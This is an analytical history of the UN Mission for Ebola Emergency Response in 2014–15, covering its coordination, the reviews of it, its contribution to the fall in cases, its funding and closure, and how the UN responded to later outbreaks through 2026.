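A new leader helped improve coordination. The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 9 December 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014) announced Ban's intention to appoint Ismail Ould Cheikh Ahmed, a Mauritanian, as Special Representative. In January Ould Cheikh Ahmed summed up his approach as "Countries–Communities–Coordination". He gave the Ebola Crisis Managers more support and put more field crisis managers in the districts. In February UNMEER set up a regional Coordination Board, which gave the main UN organisations a part in managing the response. The International Federation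 of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies also had a seat, but other non-UN humanitarian organisations generally felt they still had too little contact with the mission.

Lupel and Snyder present the change as a strength of UNMEER's flexible, staged design, with fast central decisions suited to the first months and local coordination suited to the smaller, scattered outbreaks that followed. This has some merit, but the pressure from UN organisations suggests that the shift was also a correction. Consulting NGOs and communities would have been useful in October, because their help could have prevented more infections then.

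Most of the people the United Nations team interviewed thought that even a mission with a command structure had to consult its partners and win their agreement. Yet UNMEER did not set up its Coordination Board until almost five months after the mission was created, in the same month that its leaders began planning to close the mission.

### What the reviewers concluded

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, eventually gave the harshest verdict. In May, in its first report, WHO's *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), the panel called Ban's leadership in creating UNMEER essential for gaining governments' support and money, but said it needed to study whether the mission was a good model. By July, its members had visited the affected countries and "strongly" advised against another UN mission for emergencies with health consequences.

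They objected that UNMEER had bypassed existing mechanisms, was unwieldy and took too long to set up. They also thought the mission might not have been necessary if WHO had brought in the wider relief system in the spring or summer. That is a strong criticism of the earlier response, but it leaves open what Ban should have done in mid-September, after those months had passed. For future crises, they preferred a high-level envoy to raise political support and an operational coordinator based in the region.

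In the Overseas Development Institute's study, DuBois and colleagues also favoured the existing relief system and saw merit in declaring a level-three emergency early, with clusters in all three countries. They saw the problems as part of a long-standing pattern in which aid organisations were dedicated and resourceful but poorly prepared and too distant from local communities. Yet they described the events around UNMEER's creation as a "turning point", when fear and paralysis gave way to cooperation. This supports the defenders' best argument, that a visible new mission could prompt governments to act in a way that activating a few clusters could not.

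*Saving Lives*, by Adam Kamradt-Scott and his co-authors, highlighted numerous problems in coordinating the response to disasters that are both humanitarian and medical. The front-line responders' complaint that they barely encountered UNMEER's staff comes from this study. It also recommended an independent evaluation team for every humanitarian operation, according to *Foreign military response crucial to Ebola crisis*, a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Such a team could have recorded UNMEER's problems as they happened, so that reviewers relied less on interviews a year later.

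Banbury left the UN in 2016 and condemned its "colossal mismanagement" and slow personnel system in a *New York Times* opinion article, *I Love the U.N., but It Is Failing*. He wrote that in Accra he had broken the rules to hire an anthropologist who could explain burial customs. His criticism helps to explain UNMEER's recruitment problems, but it does not address the complaints about the mission's relations with OCHA and NGOs, for which he shared responsibility as its first head. Faster hiring would also not have clarified the role of the mission's field crisis managers.

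The Secretary-General's review drew on the most evidence about UNMEER. Between September and December 2015, the UN team conducted 175 interviews, which it did not attribute to individuals, and visited Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. It also held three round tables: one in New York with ambassadors from 22 countries, one with the heads of 20 UN bodies and all three former heads of UNMEER, and one in Dakar with 40 people from governments, NGOs and UN regional offices.

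Participants supported the idea of UNMEER and wanted the UN to keep the option of a special mission, but they wanted any successor to be smaller and to make more use of existing organisations. They valued UNMEER's leadership, logistics and immediate funding, but thought it added much less when it became involved in technical work.

Ban created UNMEER, and his Executive Office oversaw it and then ran the review with the International Peace Institute. Ban told participants that he wanted candid criticism, not validation of the mission, and anonymity probably helped them speak freely. Even so, the Executive Office was in effect judging itself when the review praised its management of the crisis as "integral" to quick action. That finding deserves less weight than the criticisms of the Accra headquarters and the field crisis managers, which were embarrassing to the same office and matched what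 outside reviewers had heard.

Lupel and Snyder used much of the same research, so their favourable assessment is not fully independent. But Stocking's panel did not fully answer their argument that, by September, the UN needed someone who could both bring its separate organisations together and provide transport and equipment immediately. An envoy could have telephoned presidents and raised money, as Nabarro did, but would not have had UNMEER's helicopters, vehicles or guaranteed budget. To follow the panel's advice in another emergency, the UN would have to give those resources to an existing organisation beforehand.

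## What the mission achieved, and how far the fall in cases was due to it

UNMEER and its partners met most of their early targets and missed the final ones, but new cases still fell sharply in January 2015. Liberia's epidemic had begun to shrink before the mission's first staff arrived. Researchers have linked the decline to treatment centres, safe burials and changes in people's behaviour, and governments, charities and communities did most of that work. The mission's best-documented contributions were practical, such as moving laboratories, ambulances and equipment quickly between countries. Its effect on the number of infections cannot be separated from everyone else's.

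### The 30-60-90-day plan

On 10 October 2014, WHO, the three governments, David Nabarro and his Global Ebola Response Coalition adopted a plan with deadlines counted from 1 October.

| Deadline | Goals |
|---|---|
| 30 days | UNMEER present in four countries, with staff, aircraft, vehicles and communications to expand the response |
| 60 days (1 December) | 70 per cent of patients isolated and 70 per cent of burials safe |
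| 90 days (1 January) | 100 per cent of patients isolated, 100 per cent of burials safe, and fewer new infections in most districts |

Responders did not have to reach every patient to turn the epidemic around. If each patient infects *R* others on average at the start, cases begin to decline once transmission falls by more than

1 − 1/*R*

Estimates of *R* for West Africa ranged from 1.2 to 2.2, according to *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change*. At those values, cutting transmission by 17 to 55 per cent was enough to start a decline. Ending the epidemic was harder, because a single missed patient could start a new chain of infection.

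Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon reported on progress in regular letters to the General Assembly. In the first, which appeared in Russian as the United Nations' *Письмо Генерального секретаря от 12 ноября 2014 года* (2014), he counted the 30-day goal as met. The goal was fairly easy to meet because it set no minimum number of staff or vehicles. On 31 October responders were isolating only 28 per cent of new patients, but they were safely burying more than 78 per cent of the people reported to have died of Ebola. By 12 November, the date of the letter, the figures had risen to 48 and 87 per cent.

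In the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 January 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015), Ban reported that Guinea and Liberia had met the target of isolating 70 per cent of Ebola cases by 1 December. Sierra Leone had missed it in four districts: Port Loko, Bombali and the two that make up the Western Area, which includes Freetown. All three countries met the 60-day burial goal.

None of the three could show that it had reached 100 per cent by 1 January. The table gives the position around that date, with the last row taken from the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 February 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015) and the rest from the January letter.

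| | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment units | 5 | 13 | 19 |
| Beds in those units | 265 | 660 | 896 |
| Beds per Ebola patient | 1.9 | 13.9 | 3.6 |
| Burial teams | 63 | 89 | 101 |
| Reported bodies collected within 24 hours | 88% | About 95% | About 95% |
| New confirmed cases in the last week of December | 144 | 31 | 337 |
| New cases already on a list of known contacts (25 January) | 54% | 100% | 21% |

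The 37 treatment units had 1,821 beds. Lupel and Snyder give 18,211 beds for the same units on 1 December. This is almost certainly a misprint with an extra digit, since it would mean nearly 500 beds per unit. Ban's February letter revised the January counts for Liberia and Sierra Leone, but the total was still only 1,857.

Smaller community care centres in Liberia and Sierra Leone had another 394 beds. Even with these, the three countries had fewer than a third of the 7,000 beds that Banbury had thought they would need by 1 December. They had enough because there were far fewer patients than he had feared. By late December patients occupied about 12 per cent of Liberia's treatment beds.

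### Why the final targets were missed

According to notes of a Global Ebola Response Coalition meeting, there were enough beds and burial teams overall, but they were too concentrated in some places, and some people still avoided treatment or gave their relatives unsafe funerals. WHO's *Ebola Situation Report* (2015) of 7 January also described beds and cases as unevenly distributed.

UNMEER had recognised the geographical problem by mid-November, when it reported Banbury as saying that its strategy would shift towards smaller, more widely spread treatment facilities. But at the end of January, several Guinean districts with recent cases still had no treatment unit and had to send patients to neighbouring districts.

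Responders found it harder to win people's trust than to deliver beds. In Guinea, the number of prefectures where communities had resisted responders rose from 16 in October to 22 by the end of December. In some places, residents incited violence against response workers.

The percentages also make the response look more complete than it was, because they cover only reported patients and deaths. The share of new patients who were already on a list of known contacts is a better measure of control. In Sierra Leone that share was 21 per cent in late January, so almost four in five new patients came from chains of infection that nobody was fully tracking.

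Liberia did best on the goal of fewer new infections in most districts. Eleven of its 15 counties reported no cases in the last week of December. Guinea had just had its worst week of the epidemic.

Lupel and Snyder use the plan as a benchmark for UNMEER but note that some other responders resent it, because it measures progress only from the mission's arrival, when MSF and national health workers had been treating patients since the spring. The plan is a fair test of whether the UN did what it promised in October, but a poor measure of how much of the work UNMEER itself did, since most of the people isolating patients and burying the dead did not belong to the mission.

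### When new cases peaked

If UNMEER caused the decline, cases should have started falling after it arrived, as they did in two of the three countries. The table gives the highest weekly numbers of new cases reported in Ban's letters.

| Country | Worst period in 2014 | New cases a week | Week to 1 February 2015 | State of UNMEER at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | Mid-September | More than 450 | 5 | Not yet in the region |
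| Sierra Leone | Last week of November | 537 | 80 | Logistics working, still recruiting |
| Guinea | Week to 24 December | 156 | 39 | Close to peak staffing |

These numbers are approximate, but the order of the peaks is much clearer than their size. In his February letter, Ban put Liberia's September peak at more than 350 cases a week instead of 450, and UN figures for Guinea's last week of December range from 102 to 144.

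Liberia is the strongest evidence against giving UNMEER most of the credit for the fall in cases. The mission's first staff reached the region around 27 September, and by the end of October new confirmed cases in Liberia had dropped to about 140 a week. UNMEER then had fewer than 100 international staff, by the last available count. Because symptoms take time to appear, the drop reflects infections that people avoided days or weeks earlier.

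The fall in reported cases reflected a real decline, not just missed reports. Ban noted in November that fewer laboratory tests were coming back positive and there were fewer burials and cremations. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) used treatment-unit admissions and laboratory tests, among other data, and also found a decline in Montserrado County, which includes Monrovia and had about half of Liberia's reported cases.

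Cases fell even earlier in some districts. In Lofa County, where Liberia's epidemic began, the decline started towards the end of August. Across the border in Sierra Leone, Kailahun and neighbouring Kenema had once accounted for a quarter of the country's cases, but by late October their share of new cases was only 2.5 per cent. Kailahun eliminated transmission by December, according to *Successful Control of Ebola Virus Disease*, while the virus was still spreading fast around Freetown.

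A modelling study, *Harnessing Case Isolation and Ring Vaccination to Control Ebola*, dates the first expansion of control measures to 5 September in Liberia and 8 October in Sierra Leone. Liberia's expansion therefore began two weeks before the General Assembly endorsed UNMEER, and Sierra Leone's began only days after the mission's first staff arrived.

The mission could still have sped up a decline that others had started. Its effect could have been larger in Guinea and Sierra Leone, where cases fell after UNMEER had aircraft, vehicles and offices in place. But many other organisations were expanding at the same time, so the timing alone cannot show which of them brought cases down.

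### What reduced transmission

There is good evidence that treatment beds helped reduce cases. In Lofa, responders expanded the treatment centre in Foya from 10 beds, which had at times held up to 40 patients, to 100. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* estimates that isolation in the larger centre cut the number of people each admitted patient infected by about two-thirds. Cases fell substantially in the three weeks after it opened. The paper estimates that the outbreak would have grown for weeks longer without the larger centre, which may have saved hundreds of lives.

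Safe burials and care in the community probably mattered at least as much as large treatment units. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* models Liberia from 23 September to 31 October, with 20 per cent of patients in treatment units, 35 per cent in community settings with a lower risk of transmission, and 45 per cent at home without effective isolation. The 35 per cent figure includes the effects of safe burials and programmes to reduce contact with patients.

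The researchers then estimated how many more cases Liberia would have had if these patients had stayed at home without isolation:

| What the model removes | Additional cases by 31 October |
|---|---|
| Treatment units | 2,244 |
| Community care, safe burials and related programmes | 4,487 |
| Both | 9,097 |

The model estimated the actual total at 6,218 cases, and about two and a half times as many if Liberia had received neither kind of help. Removing both adds more cases than the sum of removing each alone, because the extra patients infect others. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how easily the virus spreads in each setting. But the results also fit the timing, since UNMEER was still setting up for most of those weeks.

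People also changed their behaviour. In one observational study, 65 per cent of those infected through funerals who answered the question said they had touched the corpse. The share fell significantly after October 2014. By then, families had seen what happened to people who washed the dead, and health workers and religious leaders were telling them how to avoid infection. It is impossible to say how much each contributed. Ban, who had created UNMEER, wrote in January that the progress was "in great measure" due to the communities.

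Governments organised much of the response. In July, Liberia set up a national system for managing it, and in August the country declared a state of emergency. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* concludes that no single factor explains the country's success. It credits government leadership, coordinated international help, sound technical work, flexibility, open communication and community efforts. UNMEER was part of the international help, as were many organisations that had arrived before it.

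MSF was among the most important of these. By early February 2015 it had treated more than 4,800 confirmed patients in the outbreak and was running eight treatment units and two transit centres with more than 650 beds. The African Union had sent more than 800 health workers. By the end of 2014, 176 organisations were running emergency programmes in the three countries.

The largest foreign efforts came from individual governments, and UNMEER commanded none of them. Ban credited French forces in Guinea, American forces in Liberia and British forces in Sierra Leone with critical support. The United States promised its 17 treatment centres in mid-September, when Liberia's cases were already at their peak, so those centres cannot have started the decline. British help had more time to affect the epidemic in Sierra Leone. The 700 beds Britain promised in September equalled more than three-quarters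 of Sierra Leone's treatment beds at the end of the year.

Cuba sent doctors and nurses, who were scarcer than buildings. Its offer was among the early ones, and in November Ban was still looking for 14 more foreign medical teams to staff treatment units. Lupel and Snyder count Cuba, Britain and the United States among the governments that played major roles.

These contributions are very difficult to separate statistically because so many began together. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* estimates how the virus's rate of spread changed in nine districts between August 2014 and January 2015. It notes that new treatment centres opened there just as responders were trying to improve community engagement and make funerals safer. UNMEER's effect is even harder to isolate because its work consisted largely of helping others do these things.

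### What the projection of 1.4 million cases assumed

The most alarming projection of the epidemic is a poor measure of what UNMEER achieved, because it assumed that nobody would add to the existing control measures and that communities would not change their behaviour. The US Centers for Disease Control made this projection in September, estimating 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases, which the researchers believed were the majority.

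By 31 December the two countries had reported 17,464 cases. Applying the same correction factor of 2.5 gives about 44,000, still far below the projection.

The gap shows how dangerous it would have been to do nothing more, but not what would have happened without UNMEER, because the treatment centres, burial teams, foreign doctors and frightened families would still have been there. Liberia's epidemic was also slowing around the time the estimate appeared.

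In a statement to the General Assembly on 20 January, Banbury's successor, Ould Cheikh Ahmed, recalled the forecast of 10,000 new cases a week. He credited "the global response" with preventing this and attributed a large part of the progress to the affected communities.

### The Western Area surge

UNMEER's practical help is easier to trace, because there are records of what it moved and where. Its helicopters carried blood samples to laboratories and flew rapid-response teams to remote parts of Liberia. By the time it closed, the UN had donated 359 vehicles to governments and other responders.

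Carrying rapid-response teams was probably a good use of helicopters. In nine remote Liberian outbreaks between August and December 2014, transmission fell by 94 per cent after community measures began, according to *Decreased Ebola Transmission after Rapid Response to Outbreaks in Remote Areas*. Patients who reached a treatment unit were 90 per cent less likely to infect others than those who died in the community. But UNMEER's flights could have helped only in the later outbreaks, and some villagers may have become more careful before the teams arrived.

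The surge campaign in Sierra Leone's Western Area is the best example of the mission filling an urgent gap. In the last week of November Sierra Leone had more than four-fifths of all new confirmed cases in the three countries, and the area around Freetown was short of beds. Banbury and Nabarro visited President Ernest Bai Koroma at the start of December to discuss what to do. On 3 December the UN sent an emergency team to the country's National Ebola Response Centre, and the government and UNMEER launched the surge on 17 December.

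UNMEER found organisations to provide beds and places for patients to recover. It helped add 200 treatment beds within days and flew in more than 30 ambulances. After organising a cross-border meeting in Liberia on 9 December, it helped move a European Union laboratory from Foya, where cases had stopped, to Freetown. Sierra Leone's treatment capacity almost doubled in December, and by the end of the month the Western Area had 620 beds.

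New confirmed cases in Sierra Leone fell from 537 in the last week of November to 337 in the last week of December and 117 in the week to 18 January. The surge had been running for only two weeks by the end of December, so much of that month's fall probably came from infections that people had avoided before it began. The surge is a more plausible cause of January's steeper fall, though Ban had expected closer surveillance to raise recorded cases at first.

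There is strong evidence that the mission sped up the arrival of beds, ambulances and the laboratory. The number of infections this prevented is unknown, because the government, Britain, charities and residents were all part of the same campaign.

### The office in Mali

As a regional mission, UNMEER could extend its work to Mali when Ebola spread there, but the Malian government had done most of the essential work before UNMEER's office opened.

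Mali's first patient was a two-year-old girl who had travelled from Guinea with her grandmother to Kayes, in the west of the country. She died on 24 October, and nobody is known to have caught the disease from her. A separate case, reported in the capital, Bamako, on 11 November, led to six more. Mali had eight cases and six deaths in all.

Mali's president, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, asked UNMEER to open an office in Bamako. By 26 November the office was working, with Ibrahima Socé Fall, a Senegalese doctor, as Ebola Crisis Manager. UNMEER could send equipment straight from Liberia without waiting for a new mandate or budget, which a mission confined to one country could not easily have done. The UN peacekeeping mission in Mali also lent staff and supplies and helped the government trace contacts.

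Mali had been preparing for Ebola since May. Once the virus arrived, the government set up an emergency operations centre and appointed a coordinator who reported directly to the president. The last contacts finished their 21 days of monitoring on 15 December, so they must have been exposed by about 24 November. UNMEER's office there was not running until two days later, so it probably did more to support monitoring than to stop transmission.

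Nigeria and Senegal had also contained imported cases, and both were free of Ebola by 20 October without an UNMEER office. Ban credited early detection, firm political leadership, public information and strong support from partner organisations. A prepared country could therefore contain a small outbreak without an UNMEER office. An office was still a useful precaution in Mali, which declared itself free of Ebola on 18 January.

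### Whether the mission unlocked the money

Lupel and Snyder consider the boost to global support among UNMEER's most important achievements. They compare the $155 million donors had delivered by September 2014 with the $5.1 billion the response had received by January 2015. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that funding grew 33-fold.

The $155 million is *Time* magazine's count of money already delivered. The $5.1 billion comes from Nabarro's office and includes money from governments, international financial institutions and private donors, but only 49 per cent of it had been paid out. The amount paid out, about $2.5 billion, matches the humanitarian aid that Ould Cheikh Ahmed told the Assembly donors had provided. Counting only money paid out, the increase was about 16-fold, though the comparison is rough because *Time* and Nabarro's office may not have counted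 the same kinds of aid.

The $5.1 billion also went to the whole response. UNMEER and Nabarro's office together cost less than $80 million, under 2 per cent of that sum, and member states paid for them separately through their UN dues.

The figures for the UN's Ebola appeal are more consistent, and show that funding rose very quickly after September. In mid-September the UN asked for $988 million, and by 12 November it had $656 million, according to UNMEER's *Situation report Ebola* (2014). The UN then raised the appeal to $1.5 billion. By the time of Ban's January letter, donors had given, committed or pledged more than $1.16 billion.

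It is much less clear that UNMEER caused the rise. Staff from several UN organisations told the United Nations lessons-learned team that the mission's creation had made it easier to raise money. They were in a good position to know, and a visible new operation probably reassured donors that someone would use their money. But the Security Council declared Ebola a threat to peace in the same week, and the United States and Britain had already made their largest promises. Soon afterwards the virus reached Spain and the United States, which gave rich countries another reason to pay.

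The Ebola Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund is more direct evidence of what the new arrangements added. By 31 December it had $141 million in pledges and deposits. It paid out more than $105 million in November and December, including $34 million for the World Food Programme's transport and supply work. But some of its donors would probably have given through existing UN appeals without the fund.

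## How the mission ended, and what the UN did in later emergencies

UNMEER closed on 31 July 2015, while Guinea and Sierra Leone were still reporting Ebola cases. In later emergencies the UN relied on coordinators, a reformed WHO and procedures agreed in advance. By 2026 these changes had cut the time between confirming an Ebola outbreak and declaring an international health emergency from 139 days to two. But the epidemic that followed that declaration still grew faster than the one in West Africa, because the response was short of money, staff and safe access.

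### Closing before the last case

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had promised in September 2014 to disband UNMEER once the grave threat had passed, but he did not say how to judge when it had. Planning for the closure began in February 2015, when the three countries were still reporting about 120 new cases a week. Susana Malcorra, Ban's chief of staff, led a retreat in Accra where participants drew up a timetable and benchmarks. UN policy recommends planning a closure early so that the organisations taking over have time to raise money and hire people.

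According to the United Nations' *Lessons learned exercise on the coordination activities* (2016), Ban's review of the mission, people in the affected countries resisted the announcement of its closure because they feared that the outbreak would look finished and donors would stop giving. Nabarro prepared messages for different audiences to counter this impression. Some interviewees thought the UN should have talked to its partners about the closure sooner and more often. The fear was reasonable, since Ban had used the mission's creation to signal urgency and closing it could easily suggest that the urgency had passed.

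The offices closed in stages:

| Office | Closed in 2015 | The epidemic there |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | 31 March | Free of Ebola since 18 January |
| Liberia | 31 May | WHO declared it over on 9 May; new cases appeared on 29 June |
| Accra headquarters | 31 May, except as a transit hub | No cases in Ghana |
| Guinea and Sierra Leone | 31 July | Both still reporting a few cases |

Liberia was an early test of the plan. A 17-year-old boy died of Ebola four weeks after UNMEER's office there closed, and Liberia and its remaining partners stopped the new cluster at six confirmed cases. Sierra Leone's main outbreak ended in November and Guinea's in late December, five months after the mission closed. All three countries later had small flare-ups, mostly because the virus can persist in survivors, but contained them quickly.

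On 1 August WHO took over from UNMEER through a new arrangement called the Inter-agency Collaboration on Ebola. The Ebola Crisis Managers stayed on under WHO, while the resident coordinators, the UN's permanent representatives in each country, led the recovery. The heads of the UN organisations settled these roles only in June and July, after a workshop in Dakar in May. WHO now had senior managers in each country and OCHA's coordinators in the districts, both of which it had lacked in the summer of 2014. But it was dealing with a handful of cases a week, so the handover is weak evidence of whether the same arrangement could have managed the epidemic at its height.

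The UN finished disposing of the mission's property on 31 August 2015, a month after the closure. The durable equipment that UNMEER still held had cost $19.2 million and was now worth about half that. Other UN missions received 2,308 items, which had cost $9.2 million and were now worth $5.9 million. Governments and charities received 871 items, which had cost $10.1 million and were now worth $2.2 million. The other missions therefore got the newer or more durable equipment. UNMEER also oversaw the donation of 810 items that donors had supplied and the UN had never owned.

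### The High-Level Panel's line of command

Ban had already set up an outside panel in April 2015 to advise on how the UN should handle the next epidemic. Jakaya Kikwete, then president of Tanzania, led the High-Level Panel on the Global Response to Health Crises, which published its findings in early 2016. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, counted 27 recommendations.

The United Nations panel wanted WHO to run the response to a serious outbreak. WHO would set up an emergency centre whose head could direct its regional and country offices during a crisis. If an outbreak was not already part of a humanitarian emergency, the whole UN would follow a single line of command, with WHO's Director-General reporting to the Secretary-General.

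This design did not include another UNMEER. It kept the mission's main idea, that someone must be in charge of the whole UN response, but gave the job to a permanent organisation. The Director-General's cooperation would still be voluntary, as it had been in 2014.

Because authority would be of little use without money, the panel also asked states to raise their compulsory payments to WHO by at least 10 per cent and to put $300 million into an emergency fund. In 2017 states agreed to a 3 per cent rise. The panel also proposed a High-Level Council on Global Public Health Crises within the General Assembly, to provide political leadership and help prepare a summit in 2018, as IISD reported. The Assembly did not create the council. Instead, WHO and the World Bank set up a monitoring board in 2018, which publishes warnings about poor preparation but cannot require anyone to act on them.

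### WHO's Health Emergencies Programme

WHO's member states were more willing to approve reform than to fund it. In May 2016 they approved the Health Emergencies Programme, which put outbreak and relief work at headquarters, regional and country levels under one budget and one executive director, who reports to the Director-General. This gave staff a clearer line of command than in 2014, although regional directors kept much of the day-to-day management in their regions.

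The Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which the World Health Assembly had created a year earlier, lets WHO start work before an appeal has raised any money. WHO can release the first sums within 24 hours, but it depends on voluntary donations from governments to refill the fund after each withdrawal. The fund's original target of $100 million is enough to send the first teams and supplies but not to pay for the response to a long epidemic.

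Relief organisations also settled the argument that had stopped them from acting in August 2014. At the end of 2016 the Inter-Agency Standing Committee adopted procedures for declaring its highest level of emergency for an infectious disease, in consultation with WHO. Two years later it renamed this level a "system-wide scale-up", which ended the confusion with WHO's own level three.

### Eastern Congo, 2018 to 2020

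The first severe test of the new arrangements came in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which declared an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu province on 1 August 2018. The health ministry led the response with support from WHO, which moved far more quickly at the start than it had in 2014. Vaccination began a week after the declaration with an experimental vaccine that had proved effective in Guinea, and more than 300,000 people eventually received it.

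Dozens of armed groups operated in the part of the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo where Ebola broke out in 2018, and many residents distrusted both the government and the foreigners who arrived with police escorts. Attackers burned treatment centres and killed health workers. Much as in West Africa, the response had medical leadership for months before the wider UN put anyone in charge of the non-medical problems.

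On 23 May 2019, almost ten months after the declaration and with more than 1,800 people infected, the UN appointed David Gressly as Ebola Emergency Response Coordinator. Gressly was deputy head of the UN peacekeeping mission in Congo, MONUSCO. He took charge of security, political contacts, logistics and money, while WHO kept control of the health work, which Ibrahima Socé Fall led. Fall had run UNMEER's office in Mali. Within about a week the Standing Committee activated the scale-up, its first for an infectious disease. WHO did not declare an international health emergency until 17 July, after its expert committee had advised against it three times.

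Gressly's appointment was close to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel's 2015 recommendation for an operational coordinator based in the region. A peacekeeping mission with aircraft and bases was already there, so the UN could add a coordinator to it without building a new body. But many residents saw the peacekeepers as a party to the conflict, so closer ties with them made it harder for health workers to appear neutral.

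Gressly's effect is as difficult to measure as UNMEER's. New cases had peaked at about 120 a week in April, before he arrived, and then fell slowly until the outbreak ended on 25 June 2020, with 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths. The scale-up also showed the danger of hiring quickly with weak checks. An independent commission later identified 83 people accused of sexual abuse during the response, 21 of whom had worked for WHO.

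The Standing Committee already had suitable procedures, in place since 2016, but used them only after a delay of about 300 days. The procedures did not require anyone to act at a particular number of cases or deaths.

### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic reached almost every country, so it required a different kind of coordination, and governments ran their own responses. WHO learned of the first cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019 and declared an international health emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its committee had split on whether to do so. On 4 February, Ban's successor, António Guterres, activated the UN's crisis management team under Michael Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme. The UN had never used this team for a health crisis before.

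A regional field mission would have made little sense for COVID-19. UNMEER had moved people and equipment from places with few cases to places with many, but in the spring of 2020 nearly every government wanted the same masks, tests and ventilators at once. The UN relied on its existing country teams, and WHO and the World Food Programme worked together on supplies and transport. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee activated its humanitarian scale-up on 17 April.

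The Security Council took much longer. On 23 March Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries at war could deal with the virus. The Council backed him in resolution 2532, adopted on 1 July, 100 days after his appeal and 153 days after WHO's alert. In 2014 it had acted 41 days after the alert. By the time the Council adopted the 2020 resolution, the world had recorded more than ten million cases.

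The main cause was a quarrel between the United States and China over whether the text should mention WHO, which the American government accused of favouring China. Ebola had not divided the Council's permanent members in this way, but in 2020 these two were blaming each other for the pandemic. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted its first resolution on the pandemic on 2 April. This strengthens the case for the route Ban took with UNMEER, which needed the Assembly's support but not the Council's.

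### The outbreaks of 2025

Two outbreaks in 2025 showed that the ordinary system can work well when a government finds the virus early. Uganda declared an outbreak in its capital, Kampala, on 30 January and began a vaccine trial within days. It recorded 14 cases and declared the outbreak over on 26 April. Congo declared another in Kasai province on 4 September, and it ended on 1 December after 64 cases and 45 deaths.

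National health authorities led both responses, with WHO's help. Neither outbreak came near the size at which a special UN mission would have been useful. But these easy successes provide little evidence about how to handle a large epidemic in a war zone, which Congo faced less than six months later.

### The epidemic of 2026

On 15 May 2026 Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola that had no approved vaccine or treatment, in the north-eastern province of Ituri. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international health emergency two days later, after consulting the affected governments, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, followed on 18 May, according to *DRC* (2026), an interview from the French research institute IRIS.

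Supplies also moved quickly. WHO delivered 11.5 tonnes within 72 hours, partly from emergency hubs in Dakar and Nairobi (WHO, 2026). Peacekeeping aircraft had flown in 11 tons of equipment by 20 May, according to *MONUSCO supports Ebola response efforts in DR Congo* (2026) from UNMAS, the UN's mine-clearance service. By contrast, UNMEER's first staff reached West Africa more than six months after Guinea confirmed the virus.

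Several organisations shared the leadership. WHO and Africa CDC launched a joint six-month plan on 5 June, which WHO costed at $518 million. On 27 June Tedros and Tom Fletcher, the head of OCHA, jointly endorsed Julien Harneis as Senior Ebola Coordinator (ANI, *WHO Endorses Ebola Coordinator in DRC Amid Outbreak*, 2026). Their joint letter was a sensible answer to the old split between medical and operational authority, because neither organisation could later say that the coordinator belonged to the other. Harneis also worked close to the patients, unlike UNMEER's managers in Accra. In July he briefed the press from Bunia, Ituri's capital, and told journalists in Geneva that he was returning there (Harneis, *DR Congo Ebola Response Making Progress, but More Support Urgently Needed*, 2026).

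The UN released up to $60 million in May, and the Standing Committee had activated its scale-up by 9 July. UN News' *World must move faster on Ebola response for DR Congo* (2026) lists both among the UN's main measures but does not list a new mission, though officials may have discussed one in private.

Despite these measures, the outbreak grew faster than the response. According to Xinhua's *UN officials urge stronger Ebola response in DR Congo* (2026), Harneis said on 29 July that cases were doubling every 20 days and that the response was growing much more slowly. Carl Skau, acting head of the World Food Programme, said that 1,000 people had died in two months, a toll that had taken eight months to reach in West Africa. By 25 August, Congo had 5,713 confirmed cases and about 500 new ones a week, according to Xinhua's *UN chief regrets lack of int'l attention to Ebola, calls for action*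 (2026).

The rapid growth then stopped, but the epidemic did not shrink. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, or about 490 new cases a week since late August. Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases but were counting down to the end of their outbreaks. West Africa had 5,335 suspected and confirmed cases 176 days after Guinea confirmed the virus. After 186 days, Congo had more than twice that number in confirmed cases alone.

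### Why the early alert was not enough

Genetic evidence suggests that the virus had been circulating in Congo since mid-February, about three months before the declaration. It had spread unidentified in Guinea for roughly as long. WHO had learned to raise the alarm quickly once a laboratory confirmed Ebola, but that could not make up for discovering the outbreak late.

Conditions in eastern Congo were also worse than in West Africa. McGill University's *As Ebola Returns to Eastern DRC* notes that an armed group occupied Goma, the region's logistics centre, and that the peacekeepers had been withdrawing. Joanne Liu, MSF's president during the West African epidemic, wrote in *Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu* that contact tracers were reaching only 21 per cent of the contacts they had identified. People set fire to a treatment centre five days after WHO's alert, and dozens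 of patients fled. Of the 720 people who died in the three weeks before WHO's November update, 452 died outside treatment centres.

The United States, once the largest foreign partner in Liberia, had left WHO in January 2026, and no coordinator could repair that break. Health Policy Watch's *US Support for Ebola Response is Unclear* reports that the US government told American health experts not to deal with WHO officials, and that the head of Africa CDC did not know how much American money had been paid or to whom.

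Money arrived slowly and unevenly. By 23 August donors had pledged $1.3 billion, more than twice the cost of the joint plan, but had paid out only $333.3 million. These figures come from *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (The Independent Panel, 2026), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which was first convened to review the handling of COVID-19. The table gives three examples from the panel's figures.

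| Part of the response | Estimated need (US$ million) | Paid out (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical care | 66.5 | 0.75 |
| Infection control, sanitation and safe burials | 49.1 | 23.3 |
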